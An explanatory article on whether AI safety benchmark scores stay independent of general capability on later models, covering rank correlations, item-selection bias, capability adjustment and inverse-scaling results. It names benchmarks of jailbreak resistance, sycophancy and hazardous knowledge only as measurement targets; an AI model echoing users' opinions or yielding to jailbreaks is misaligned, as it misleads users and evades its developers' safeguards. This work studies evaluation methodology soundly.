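# Testing whether a safety benchmark stays independent of capability on models released after it was built

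## What it means to say that a safety benchmark is independent of capability

An AI safety benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models on some property related to harm, such as whether they refuse dangerous requests, repeat common falsehoods or treat demographic groups alike. A capability benchmark has the same form, but it measures how well a model does tasks such as exam questions or mathematics problems. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) review 210 safety benchmarks and distinguish capability, which is descriptive, from safety, which is normative. GPT-5 is more coherent and knows more than GPT-2, yet it may count as less safe because it can help with weapon design and GPT-2 cannot. Of the benchmarks in the review, 79% rely on pass or fail rates.

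The builders of some safety benchmarks claim that their benchmarks' scores are independent of general capability, meaning that a stronger model does not score higher or lower merely because it is stronger. This matters because capability rises from one generation of models to the next. If a safety score rises along with it, a developer can train a larger model, change nothing about how the model handles harm, and still report progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting capability gains as safety gains.

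A safety benchmark can end up measuring capability without any intent to mislead. One item in BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that the passage gives no way of knowing. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that a model might pick John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons poorly. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that model rankings on BBQ accuracy agree more closely with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result developers report in recent commercial releases.

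### Measuring the link to capability

A safety benchmark's subject is a poor guide to whether its scores correlate with capability. Ren and colleagues set out the verbal arguments for and against several areas of safety research, found them unreliable, and proposed measuring the correlation instead.

They begin with a table of results that has a row for each model and a column for each of twelve capability benchmarks, including MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). They rescale every column to mean 0 and variance 1 so that a benchmark with widely spread scores does not dominate the others.

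The next step reduces each row to one number. Principal component analysis looks for the set of weights, one per benchmark, whose weighted sum varies most from model to model. That set of weights is the first principal component. If B is the rescaled table and w₁ to w₁₂ are the weights, the capability score of model i is

w₁·Bᵢ₁ + w₂·Bᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂·Bᵢ₁₂.

Models that do well on one capability benchmark tend to do well on the rest, so the sum behaves much like a weighted average of them all. The sum accounted for 70.8% of the variance among chat models, which have had further training to follow instructions, and 78.3% among base models, which have not. The score is relative to the models in the table, so a value of 2 has no meaning outside it.

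Finally they turn each safety benchmark so that a higher score means safer, and compute Spearman's rank correlation between safety score and capability score. Spearman's measure, written ρ, discards the scores and keeps only the order of the models. With n models, no ties, and d the difference between a model's two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

A rank correlation compares two orderings of the same models. It equals 1 when the orderings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. A safety benchmark's capability correlation is the rank correlation between models' scores on the benchmark and their capability scores.

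Five invented models and two capability benchmarks are enough to follow the arithmetic. All three safety columns are percentages, and higher is safer.

| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Capability score | Truthful answers | Jailbreaks resisted | Hazardous questions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | −1.89 | 52 | 70 | 90 |
| B | 50 | 45 | −0.72 | 61 | 64 | 84 |
| C | 60 | 40 | −0.45 | 58 | 81 | 86 |
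| D | 70 | 60 | 0.95 | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| E | 80 | 75 | 2.12 | 77 | 68 | 60 |

Model A's knowledge score of 40 is 1.41 standard deviations below the column's mean, and its reasoning score of 30 is 1.26 below. With only two benchmarks, positively correlated, the first principal component always gives them equal weights of 0.71, so A's capability score is 0.71 × (−1.41 − 1.26), or −1.89. The capability ranks run from 1 for A to 5 for E. On truthful answers, the ranks are 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5. Two models are each one rank away from their capability rank, so the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. On jailbreaks (prompts meant to get a model to ignore its restrictions), the ranks are 3, 1, 5, 4 and 2, the squared differences add up to 18, and ρ is 0.1. On hazardous questions, where a model counts as safe if it lacks the knowledge to answer, the squared differences add up to 38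 and ρ is −0.9.

### What the first measurements found

Ren and colleagues presented their results at NeurIPS 2024, a machine learning conference. They used 26 chat and 27 base language models, all with openly available weights and from 2024 or earlier, so the figures don't cover newer models. They used the average correlation between capability benchmarks, which was 0.675 for chat models, as a reference point and treated anything below 0.40 as low. About half of the safety benchmarks had high correlations with capability.

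| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Not favouring stereotyped sentences | 0.29 | −0.32 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not guessing from stereotypes | −0.37 | 0.31 |
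| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | Withholding harmful help under attack | −0.31 | −0.79 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 | −0.66 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.89 | −0.91 |

Familiar safety categories did not predict how strongly a benchmark correlated with capability. ANLI, a set of reading questions written to fool language models, and GCG, an automated method of generating jailbreaks, both count as tests of adversarial robustness. Among chat models, the correlation with capability was 0.82 for ANLI and −0.28 for GCG.

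The choice of metric could matter as much as the choice of items. Ren and colleagues scored chat models' confidence on MMLU questions with two metrics meant to capture calibration, the match between how sure a model is and how often it is right. They then correlated each metric with plain accuracy, rather than with the capability score. The correlation was 0.96 for the Brier score and 0.20 for root-mean-square calibration error. They differ because the Brier score is the squared calibration error plus a second term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate.

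### What counts as flat

A safety benchmark is flat if its capability correlation, or the slope of safety score on capability score, falls within a margin around zero that was fixed in advance, called the flatness margin. The slope is the number of points the safety score changes for each unit of capability score. Unlike a rank correlation, it shows how large the change is.

A benchmark that correlates negatively with capability is not independent of it. Ren and colleagues apply their cut-off only to positive correlations, so they class MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that tests for power-seeking and harmful conduct, as having a low correlation, at −0.50. A margin of 0.40 on both sides of zero would exclude it. WMDP, at −0.89, is tied to capability as closely as QuALITY is. Ren and colleagues do not regard such benchmarks as open to safetywashing, because a model cannot look safer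 on them by being more capable. However, a weak model does look safe on them because it lacks knowledge, and a reader who takes the score as independent of capability will mistake that weakness for safety.

A flat result is also uninformative when every model scores about the same. If the five invented models scored 99.0, 99.2, 99.1, 99.4 and 99.5 on some test, the slope would be negligible, but the rank correlation would be 0.9 because ranking ignores how small the differences are. A rerun could easily shuffle those scores, and the correlation could then be near zero. Neither correlation would be informative. Ren and colleagues found such a case in MoralChoice, on which most models scored around 100%. Desai and colleagues excluded four benchmarks on which the normalised gap between the best model and the median model was below 0.05, before computing anything else. A claim of flatness needs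 a check like this to establish that the models differ on the benchmark at all.

Flatness is also not evidence that a benchmark measures safety, since a test scored by coin tosses would be flat too. In R-Judge, a model reads stored records of AI agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) computed each model's specificity, the share of harmless records that it labels harmless, and found a correlation with MMLU of only 0.16 across 20 models. But a model that called every record harmless would have perfect specificity. Flatness rules out one rival explanation of the scores, that they reflect capability. Psychometricians call this discriminant validity, a low correlation with measures of something else, and they also require convergent validity, a high correlation with other measures of the same thing. Safety benchmarks often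 do badly on convergent validity. Desai and colleagues found that pairs of refusal benchmarks, and pairs of bias benchmarks, frequently had correlations near or below zero. Nor does a high correlation with capability show that a benchmark fails to measure safety, since it may measure a real safety property that improves as models get stronger.

Builders can make a benchmark flat by dropping items on which stronger models do better, or by admitting only candidate items that show no capability trend. They can also keep the items and subtract the part of each model's score that its capability predicts, which gives a capability-adjusted score. Desai and colleagues suggest a correction like this for future work, using the first principal component. All of these adjustments require results from a set of models, called the construction panel. Flatness measured on that same panel is in-sample flatness,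 and it tends to look better than it should because the builder chose the items to produce it.

### Sampling error

Even if a benchmark's builder adjusts nothing, the correlation depends on which models happened to be in the table. Removing model E from the invented example raises the correlation for jailbreaks resisted from 0.1 to 0.6, although the benchmark is the same. This variation, which comes from measuring one set of cases rather than another, is called sampling error.

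Real panels are small enough that the choice of models can greatly change the correlation. The correlation between R-Judge specificity and MMLU was 0.85 when Wang and colleagues had run only their first nine models, and it fell to 0.16 after they added more. They also saw an apparent trade-off between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm, a test of whether an AI agent carries out harmful tasks. That correlation was −0.64 on seven models and 0.02 on eighteen. When they drew sets of seven at random from the eighteen, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

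A confidence interval measures this uncertainty. It is a range around the measured value, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. One common method, the bootstrap, draws models at random from the panel, allowing repeats, until it has a new panel of the same size, then recomputes the correlation. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Across 41 models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.34 between resistance to jailbreaks and a capability measure built from two knowledge benchmarks, with a bootstrap interval from 0.03 to 0.60. A correlation of 0.03 is close enough to zero to count as independent by any reasonable margin, while 0.60 is close to the figure for many capability benchmarks.

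The same caution applies to the 2024 results, in which CrowS-Pairs had a correlation of 0.29 with capability among 26 chat models. A standard approximation gives a confidence interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.6, but it treats the models as 26 independent cases. Eight of them were different sizes of one model, Qwen1.5, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Because the interval includes correlations of nearly 0.6 as well as zero, it does not show that CrowS-Pairs scores are unrelated to capability.

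### Flat on which models?

"This benchmark is independent of capability" can mean three things, and they need different evidence.

The most modest reading is that the benchmark's scores show no trend with capability across the models tested. This describes a finished table, so it doesn't matter which other models might have been included, and the only possible errors are measurement errors, such as a model answering differently on a second run. Wang and colleagues present several of their correlations this way, as facts about a fixed list of models. This is enough for a developer choosing only among the models on that list.

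Saying that the benchmark is flat on models of this period means generalising from the list to other models available at about the same time. This introduces sampling error, and a confidence interval is the right tool for it if the list is representative of the wider group. The list may not be representative. Ren and colleagues left closed commercial models out of their main analysis, mostly for technical reasons. The choice of group can greatly affect the result. In their data, resistance to human-written jailbreaks had a correlation with capability of −0.31 among chat models and −0.79 among base models of the same period. A builder with a margin of 0.40 would have called the benchmark flat after testing the chat models but rejected it after testing the base models.

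The strongest reading is that the benchmark will stay independent of capability on future models. No confidence interval from the existing panel covers this prediction, because nobody can sample models that do not exist yet. Statisticians make a related distinction between studies that guide action on the items studied and studies that guide action on the process that will produce more items. In the second kind, the interval describes the past output of the process, and applying it to future output requires judging that the process will stay the same. AI development gives little reason to think so. Ren and colleagues note that ANLI and a similar test for image models may have measured something distinct in earlier models, although by 2024 both had become hard to distinguish from general performance. They recommend that developers reassess benchmarks regularly as training methods change.

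Anyone who uses a safety benchmark to track progress relies on the prediction, whether or not they say so. Suppose a benchmark is flat on thirty existing models, and a year later a new model arrives with a capability score 3 units higher than its predecessor's and a safety score 9 points higher. The change in safety score is the slope times the change in capability, plus whatever else changed:

change in safety score = slope × change in capability score + remainder.

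Progress on safety here means the remainder, the part of the 9 points that capability does not account for. If the slope is still zero at the new model's level of capability, the remainder is all 9 points. If the slope there has become 3 points per unit, capability accounts for all 9 and the remainder is zero. The scores of the thirty older models are consistent with both cases, so analyzing them more carefully cannot decide between the two. That requires results from a later cohort, a set of models released after the benchmark was frozen and chosen by a rule fixed beforehand. Prospective validation means testing a flatness claim on such a cohort, under an analysis plan that predates the models in it.

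## Why a benchmark looks flatter on the models used to build it

A benchmark that looked flat on the construction panel can still show a clear correlation with capability on a later cohort, even if the cohort matches the panel in every respect that matters, including the kinds of training and the range of capability. The benchmark's contents were chosen partly on the basis of the panel's results, so part of the apparent flatness is due to chance and does not carry over to new models.

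Builders of mental tests have known about this problem since at least 1950, when Edward Cureton published "Validity, Reliability, and Baloney". Gelman (2009), in *A longstanding principle in statistics*, prints a note in which the psychologist Hal Pashler sums up Cureton's question as what a validity figure is worth if the tester computed it on the same data used to choose the items. A test's validity is how well it predicts what it is meant to predict, such as students' grades.

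In a hypothetical case, a tester writes 500 items whose answers are pure chance, gives them to 20 students, and keeps the 50 items that correlate best with the students' grades. By luck alone, those 50 items have an average correlation of about 0.4 with grades. When the tester sums the items, these chance correlations add up while the rest of the noise mostly cancels, so the total score has a correlation of about 0.95 with grades. For the next 20 students, the expected correlation between total score and grades is zero.

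Pashler came to Cureton's paper through a dispute about brain scans. He was one of the critics who had examined studies linking brain activity to personality and emotion. In about half of the studies they sampled, the researchers had computed a separate correlation for every voxel (a small cube of brain tissue), picked out the voxels with high correlations, and reported the average or the peak among those. Barrett (2009), commenting on the dispute, directly compares choosing voxels to choosing test items from a larger pool. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies of emotion”*, report that nobody disputed that this selection inflates the correlations, only the size and importance of the inflation. Of the 78 correlations in their survey that exceeded 0.74, which they had taken as the upper limit of what was plausible, 66 came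 from this kind of analysis.

Vul and colleagues knew of only one case in which someone had redone such an analysis with separate data for choosing and for measuring. The correlation dropped from about 0.81 to about 0.56, so the share of variance explained fell from 66% to 31%. They point out that one case is little evidence of the effect's typical size.

Just as the brain researchers wanted high correlations and got figures that were too high, someone building a safety benchmark who wants a low correlation with capability can get a figure that is too low.

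### Keeping the items that look flat

Suppose a builder writes several hundred candidate items, runs the construction panel on all of them, and keeps the ones on which stronger models do no better or worse than weaker ones. For each item, the builder estimates the slope of item score on capability. This estimate is the item's true slope plus an error, where the true slope is the one the builder would find with an unlimited supply of models like those in the panel.

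An item can therefore have an estimated slope of zero because its true slope and the error are both zero, or because its true slope is 0.2 and the error is −0.2. Which case is more common depends on the candidate pool. If most candidate items have true slopes well above zero, truly flat items are rare, and many of the items that look flat have positive true slopes offset by negative errors.

To work out the average, let μ be the mean of the true slopes in the pool and τ² their variance. Let the errors have mean zero and variance s², and let them be unrelated to the true slopes. The estimated slopes then have mean μ and variance τ² + s². The best straight-line prediction of the true slope from the estimated one has a gradient equal to the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the estimate. The error contributes nothing to the covariance, so the covariance is τ² and the gradient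 is τ²/(τ² + s²). The line passes through the point where both slopes equal μ, which gives

expected true slope = μ + [τ²/(τ² + s²)] × (estimated slope − μ).

For an item with an estimated slope of zero, this becomes

expected true slope = μ × s²/(s² + τ²).

If the true slopes and the errors are normally distributed, the formula gives the exact average; otherwise it gives the best linear approximation. Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean. Cases chosen for their extreme measured values tend to have true values closer to their group's average. In a pool where most items favour stronger models, an item with no visible trend is an extreme case.

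Suppose the capability score is scaled to have a variance of 1 across the panel, and the noise in each item score also has a variance of 1. Noise here means everything apart from capability: the model's safety training, its reaction to a particular wording, and the luck of a single run. With these variances, the error variance of a least-squares slope is 1 divided by the number of models. Suppose also that the pool's true slopes have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.15, so τ² is 0.0225.

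With 20 models, s² is 0.05, and an item whose measured slope is zero has an expected true slope of 0.30 × 0.05/0.0725, or about 0.21. A true slope of 0.2 with an error of −0.2 is about four times as common as a true slope of zero with no error. With 100 models, s² is 0.01 and the expected true slope falls to 0.30 × 0.01/0.0325, or about 0.09.

The ratio s²/(s² + τ²) is the share of the apparent improvement from filtering that will not carry over to new models. It is 69% with a panel of 20 models and 31% with a panel of 100. The rest of the improvement is real, so filtering still helps.

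The same arithmetic applies when a builder balances items instead of judging them one by one, offsetting items that seem to favour strong models with items that seem to favour weak ones. If the estimated slopes of the chosen items average zero and the items' errors are independent of one another, the set's expected true slope is again the pool mean times that ratio.

### How averaging magnifies a small slope

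A slope of 0.21 is very hard to detect in a single item, where capability would have a correlation of 0.20 with scores and account for about 4% of their variance. But a benchmark score averages many items, which reduces the noise that hides the slope.

Suppose the benchmark has 100 items, and each item's score rises by 0.3 for every standard deviation of a safety trait that is unrelated to capability. Psychometricians call this figure the item's loading on the trait. The trait then accounts for 0.3², or 0.09, of each item's noise variance of 1, and the other 0.91 is specific to the item. In the average of 100 items, the trait's contribution stays at 0.09 because all the items share it, while the item-specific part shrinks to 0.91/100, or about 0.009. Capability contributes the square of the slope, 0.207², or about 0.043, where 0.207 is the 20-model slope with one more decimal place. The total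 variance is 0.142 and its square root is 0.377, so the correlation between benchmark score and capability is 0.207/0.377, or about 0.55. The rank correlation would be slightly lower, at around 0.53.

On the construction panel, the same 100 items have estimated slopes of about zero, so their average has a capability correlation of about zero. Without filtering, 100 items drawn from the pool would have a correlation of 0.69. To the builder, filtering seems to remove almost all of the correlation, but on new models it only lowers it to 0.55, well above the 0.40 cut-off that Ren and colleagues used for a low correlation.

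Making the benchmark longer does not help. Ten such items would have a correlation of 0.44, a hundred have 0.55, and an unlimited number would have 0.57. Averaging over more items reduces the noise, but the true slopes of the retained items tend to go in the same direction, so they don't cancel out. Using more models does help, as the next table shows for the same invented pool.

| Models in the construction panel | Error variance of a slope | Expected true slope of an item that looks flat | Capability correlation of 100 such items on new models |
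|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| 400 | 0.0025 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

These figures depend on the assumed pool. A pool with a lower mean slope would leave a smaller slope after selection. A weaker safety trait would raise the final correlation with capability, because safety would account for less of the variation in scores. Twenty models may also provide only as much information as 12 or 15 independent ones if several are different sizes of the same model.

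The builder cannot detect this problem from a confidence interval computed on the same models. For a correlation of zero on 20 models, the standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about −0.44 to 0.44, which excludes the 0.55 in the example. Bootstrapping the finished benchmark has the same weakness, because it resamples the models whose chance results determined which items were chosen.

Running the same panel again is also a weak check, and testing different models is stricter. A second run changes the random variation in each answer, but a model that responded unusually to a question's wording the first time will probably do so again. The brain-scan reanalysis that lowered 0.81 to 0.56 had a similar limitation, because it used separate scanning runs of the same people. Vul and colleagues call this less conservative than testing on different people, and they allow that the stricter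 test may be the right one.

Vul and colleagues also say that nobody can calculate the inflation in a given study and correct for it, because it depends on the true effects and the noise, which are unknown. This seems too pessimistic when a benchmark builder has kept the results for the rejected items. In the 20-model example, the estimated slopes across the whole pool would have a variance of about 0.0725. Subtracting the error variance of 0.05, which the regressions supply, gives an estimate of about 0.0225 for τ². The pool mean needs no correction because it is calculated before any items are selected. The builder can then apply the formula. The result is still an estimate that relies on the assumptions about the errors, and a reader who sees only the surviving items cannot compute it.

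### Subtracting the part that capability predicts

A builder can also keep every item and publish capability-adjusted scores. The usual method is to fit a straight line that predicts safety score from capability score on the construction panel, then subtract the predicted safety score from each model's actual one. The difference, called the residual, is the adjusted score.

Adjusted scores have no linear trend with capability on the panel, and it is easy to show that they could not have had one. Let c be a model's capability score measured from the panel's mean, and let y be its safety score. Least squares gives the slope b = Σcy/Σc² and an intercept a equal to the mean safety score. The adjusted score is r = y − a − b·c. Multiplying each model's adjusted score by its capability and adding up over the panel gives

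Σcr = Σcy − a·Σc − b·Σc².

The middle term is zero because the c values are measured from their own mean. The last term equals Σcy by the definition of b, so the sum is zero, and so is the covariance between adjusted score and capability. This would happen with any values of y, even ones unrelated to safety, so the zero covariance is not evidence that the benchmark is independent of capability.

The five invented models of the previous section scored 52, 61, 58, 70 and 77 for truthful answers, and these scores had a rank correlation of 0.9 with capability. The fitted line rises by 6.27 points per unit of capability score, and the adjusted scores are 0.28, 1.94, −2.80, 0.46 and 0.12. Their ordinary correlation with capability, which is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, is exactly zero. Their rank correlation with capability is −0.3, because fitting the line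 guarantees zero only for the ordinary correlation. On a large panel of models, the rank correlation is usually close to zero too, unless the relation between score and capability is strongly curved.

On new models the guarantee lapses. Suppose that their safety scores follow y = α + β·c + u, where β is the true slope and u is everything unrelated to capability. Subtracting the old line gives

r = (α − a) + (β − b)·c + u.

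The adjusted score therefore has a leftover slope of β − b, the true slope minus the builder's estimate. If the later models resemble the earlier ones, this difference is the sampling error of that estimate with its sign reversed.

When a builder subtracts the capability trend from safety scores, the trend left over on new models averages zero across many possible panels and is as likely to favour weak models as strong ones. In this respect subtraction is better than filtering, which errs in a predictable direction because the filtered items regress towards the pool's mean. But a builder has only one panel, and the error from that panel can be considerable. With 20 models, and with both capability and the unexplained part of the safety score scaled to a variance of 1, the leftover slope has a standard deviation of 1/√20, or 0.22. More than a third of such panels would leave a correlation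 beyond 0.2 in either direction on new models, and about one in twenty would leave one beyond 0.4. With 100 models, only about 4% would leave a correlation beyond 0.2.

The error also grows with distance from the panel's average capability. If the slope is off by 0.22, the adjusted score of a model three standard deviations above that average is off by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. A new flagship model, the kind people most want to judge, is likely to be that far above the average.

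On a small panel of models, adjusting the safety score for twelve separate capability benchmarks instead of one summary number makes the problem worse. With 20 models, a regression on twelve predictors unrelated to safety would on average account for 12/19, or 63%, of the variance in the safety score. An analyst would subtract most of the variation in the score, mistaking it for capability. Fitting a curve with many bends carries the same risk. *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (2019) quotes Cureton, who wrote in 1951, a year after the "Baloney" paper, that the least-squares method "fits the errors as well as the systematic trends in the data."

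A maintainer can also accidentally produce this uninformative zero by refitting the line each time new models arrive. The adjusted scores will again have no covariance with capability across the models in the new fit. New models can test whether the adjusted scores stay independent of capability only if the line was fitted before they arrived and left unchanged.

### Choosing the metric, the capability score and the models

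Even a builder who neither drops items nor subtracts anything has to choose which metric to report, which capability benchmarks go into the capability score, and which models to include. The panel's results can influence these choices. Fiedler argued in *Voodoo Correlations Are Everywhere* that the critics of the brain-scan studies had found a special case of a general problem, in which researchers choose stimuli, task settings, favourable conditions and variables, as well as voxels, in ways that inflate their results.

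The 2024 measurements give an idea of how much an analyst's choices can change the result. MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation questions whose answers a language model grades, and Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, are both meant to measure how well a model satisfies human preferences. Among chat models, Ren and colleagues found a capability correlation of 0.79 for MT-Bench and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena. Among base models, the correlation for MT-Bench was 0.64. None of these choices would make the benchmarks look independent of capability, but for a benchmark nearer the cut-off, the choice can determine whether it counts as independent, as the gap between chat and base models on human-written jailbreaks showed. Ren and colleagues also correlated safety scores with the amount of computation used in training, but they had estimates of it for only 21 of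 their 26 chat models. An analyst who switches between capability scores and training computation therefore also changes the list of models, perhaps without noticing.

The list of models can affect the correlation even when the slope stays the same. In the worked example, the 100-item benchmark had a correlation of 0.55 with capability. With the same slope but models with half the spread in capability, the correlation would be about 0.31. An analyst could halve the spread without making an unusual choice. Ren and colleagues report capability scores for eight chat models, ranging from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. Leaving out the two weakest cuts the range from 12.4 to 6.7, and an analyst could easily defend this by arguing that nobody deploys such weak models for serious work.

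Each of these decisions may be reasonable by itself, but they become a problem if the analyst makes them after seeing which version looks flat. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5 and the panel has 20 models. A single analysis planned in advance has roughly a 30% chance of producing a figure below 0.40. With two metrics, three capability scores and two model lists, there are twelve analyses to choose from. If they were independent, the chance that at least one fell below 0.40 would be almost 99%. Analyses of the same models overlap heavily, so the real chance is between these two figures, and estimating it requires knowing which versions the analyst tried. Even the analyst may not know this, after looking at a few plots and choosing the version that seemed most sensible.

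Ren and colleagues recommend that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability. This is good advice, but it also gives benchmark developers a motive to find a low correlation, which becomes a selling point.

In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) show what happens to results of this kind when a new model arrives. They studied researchers who use a language model to label texts and can adjust the prompt or the sampling settings until they get the answer they want. They used two tasks in which any effect had to be false. In one, a model judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, although the reviews predate the public release of such systems. In the other, it judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, when the second day was lower only about half the time. They tried 11 set-ups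 on 20 models and counted a false effect whenever a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

In the review task, 17 of 23 false effects disappeared on the next model released, as did 32 of 44 in the diary task. Thomas and colleagues also registered the procedure before the next eligible model, Grok 4.20, existed. Six of the seven set-ups that had produced a false effect on the previous model did not produce one on Grok 4.20.

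Much of this is probably chance, at least for the diary task. Each model judged 100 pairs of days, and 100 coin tosses give 53 or more heads about 31% of the time. Of the 44 false effects, 12 (27%) reappeared, about what one would expect if the first appearance did not help predict the second. The experiment concerned labelling, not a safety benchmark, but the same mechanism is at issue here. When an analyst picks the luckiest of many versions, its result is unlikely to repeat on a new model.

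Some false effects did persist, though. Thomas and colleagues also simulated a researcher who picked the set-up with the largest false effect on the current model, and another who picked the set-up that had produced false effects on the most models up to then. The share of false effects that disappeared was lower in some settings, but never below 60%. A metric on which nearly every model scores close to 100% will also look flat, both on the panel and on later models. Testing on a later cohort therefore won't reveal that such a metric can't distinguish between models, although it does expose choices that looked good by chance.

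A reader who picks the safety benchmark with the lowest capability correlation from a table of thirty is selecting among benchmarks as the builder selected among items. If scores on most of the benchmarks rise with capability, the one that appears flat is more likely than average to have had an error that lowered its measured correlation, and its correlation on new models will probably be higher. This can happen even if nobody filtered or adjusted any of the benchmarks.

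### When the bias is small

Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, argued that the gross inflation of correlations in the brain-scan studies came mainly from small samples combined with very strict thresholds for picking voxels, rather than from choosing voxels and measuring their correlations on the same data. Vul and colleagues agreed that sample size mattered. In their survey, the studies with correlations of 0.8 averaged 12 participants, and none had more than 16. But they argued that small samples and reuse of the data made each other worse.

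For benchmarks, the formula implies that the bias can be large or negligible. The gap between the apparent slope and the true one is the distance that selection has moved the average estimate, multiplied by s²/(s² + τ²). Light selection makes the first factor small, and a large panel makes the second small. If either is close to zero, there is hardly any bias.

With 400 models in the example, the items that look flat have an expected slope of only 0.03. The panels of language models described so far are much smaller. Desai and colleagues had 53 models. However, the error matters relative to the real differences between items, so a smaller panel may be enough if the candidates' true slopes differ widely, which makes the flat ones easier to identify.

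Light selection is easier to arrange. Suppose the builder with 20 models discards only the tenth of the pool with the steepest estimated slopes. The average estimated slope of the remaining items falls from 0.30 to 0.25, and their average true slope falls to 0.28. The benchmark looks flatter on the panel than it is by about 0.04, compared with 0.21 when the builder kept only items with no visible trend, but it is still far from flat. The gap also disappears if the pool's mean slope is zero, because items that look flat then regress towards zero.

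If the builder chooses items on content alone, without looking at any model's answers, there is no selection on error, so the choice of items does not bias the correlation measured on the panel. That correlation still has ordinary sampling error, which on a small panel can be large enough to produce a correlation that later vanishes. The same is true if the builder chooses items with one set of models and measures flatness with another, provided the two sets are not closely related.

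Choosing questions on "content alone" also rules out keeping only those that the best available model gets wrong, which many builders do to make a benchmark hard. These builders have computed no slope and may not have thought about capability, but their filter still biases the slope. Some questions survive it because the strongest model in the panel had an unlucky run on them, or because of a quirk that its successor will not share. Keeping them lowers that model's scores and makes the slope look lower than it will be on the next generation.

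## Why later models can break a flatness that was real

A builder who chooses items on content alone and tests them on a large panel of models avoids the selection bias described in the previous section. If the benchmark's correlation with capability is near zero on that panel, that is a fair measurement of those models. The correlation can still move away from zero on later models, because they differ systematically from the panel. Most are more capable, developers train and run them differently, and some developers gain a capability lead over others.

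### Beyond the observed range

A capability correlation near zero rules out an overall upward or downward trend across the panel, but not a bend. Suppose safety scores follow the curve 80 − 2(c − 3)², where c is capability. Models with capabilities 1 to 5 score 72, 78, 80, 78 and 72, so the correlation and the slope are both zero. On the same curve, models with capabilities 5 to 8 score 72, 62, 48 and 30, and their correlation is −0.99. An analyst who plotted the first five scores might notice the bend, but it is only 8 points deep, and a few points of noise per model would hide it. If the relation were level up to 5 and bent only afterwards, the early scores would show no sign of the bend.

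The best-documented trends that changed direction were downward rather than flat. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, and describe it in *Inverse Scaling*. Entrants submitted at least 300 examples of a task and a plot of OpenAI's GPT-3 models' performance on it. The organisers then tested the submissions on private model series from Anthropic and DeepMind to exclude tasks that merely exploited a quirk of GPT-3. Of 99 submissions, 11 won a third prize, and none met the criteria for the two higher prizes. On most of the winning tasks, performance fell with scale in the majority of the series, which covered five orders of magnitude of training computation.

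Few safety benchmarks get a check this demanding, but it had two weaknesses. First-round entrants saw results on various models before the second round, and the organisers awarded prizes partly on the private results, so those results were also subject to selection.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the eleven tasks on four sizes of Google's PaLM model, with the same prompts and scoring. The largest PaLM was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. Performance still fell with size on four tasks, but it fell and then rose on six and rose throughout on one. McKenzie and colleagues later obtained GPT-4 results on five of the tasks, and OpenAI published one for a sixth.

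| Task | What the model has to do | Trend across PaLM sizes | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence without fixing its errors | Falls, then rises | |
| Memo Trap | Give a famous phrase a new ending | Falls, then rises | Worse than chance |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a familiar symbol | Falls | |
| Prompt Injection | Ignore a command inside a text | Falls | |
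| Modus Tollens | Accept a valid logical inference | Falls, then rises | Nearly perfect |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern | Falls | Mixed |
| NeQA | Answer a question containing "not" | Falls, then rises | |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures | Falls, then rises | |
| Into the Unknown | Pick the fact that adds information | Falls | Good |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | Falls, then rises | Perfect |
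| Repetitive Algebra | Solve a sum after many similar ones | Rises | Nearly perfect |

The number of reversed trends falls from seven to three if we exclude tasks on which larger models still did worse than small ones. McKenzie and colleagues point out that this was true of the PaLM models on Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA, and it was also true of the largest and smallest models on Modus Tollens. Even three reversals show that a trend can hold across several developers' models and still fail on a larger one.

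PaLM came out in the same year as Chinchilla, one of the DeepMind models in the contest, so Wei and colleagues tested the trends on larger models more than on later ones. GPT-4, a later model, did well on Into the Unknown, where PaLM had kept getting worse, but did worse than every GPT-3 model on Memo Trap. A forecast of GPT-4's results based on PaLM's would have been too low on at least one task and too high on at least one other.

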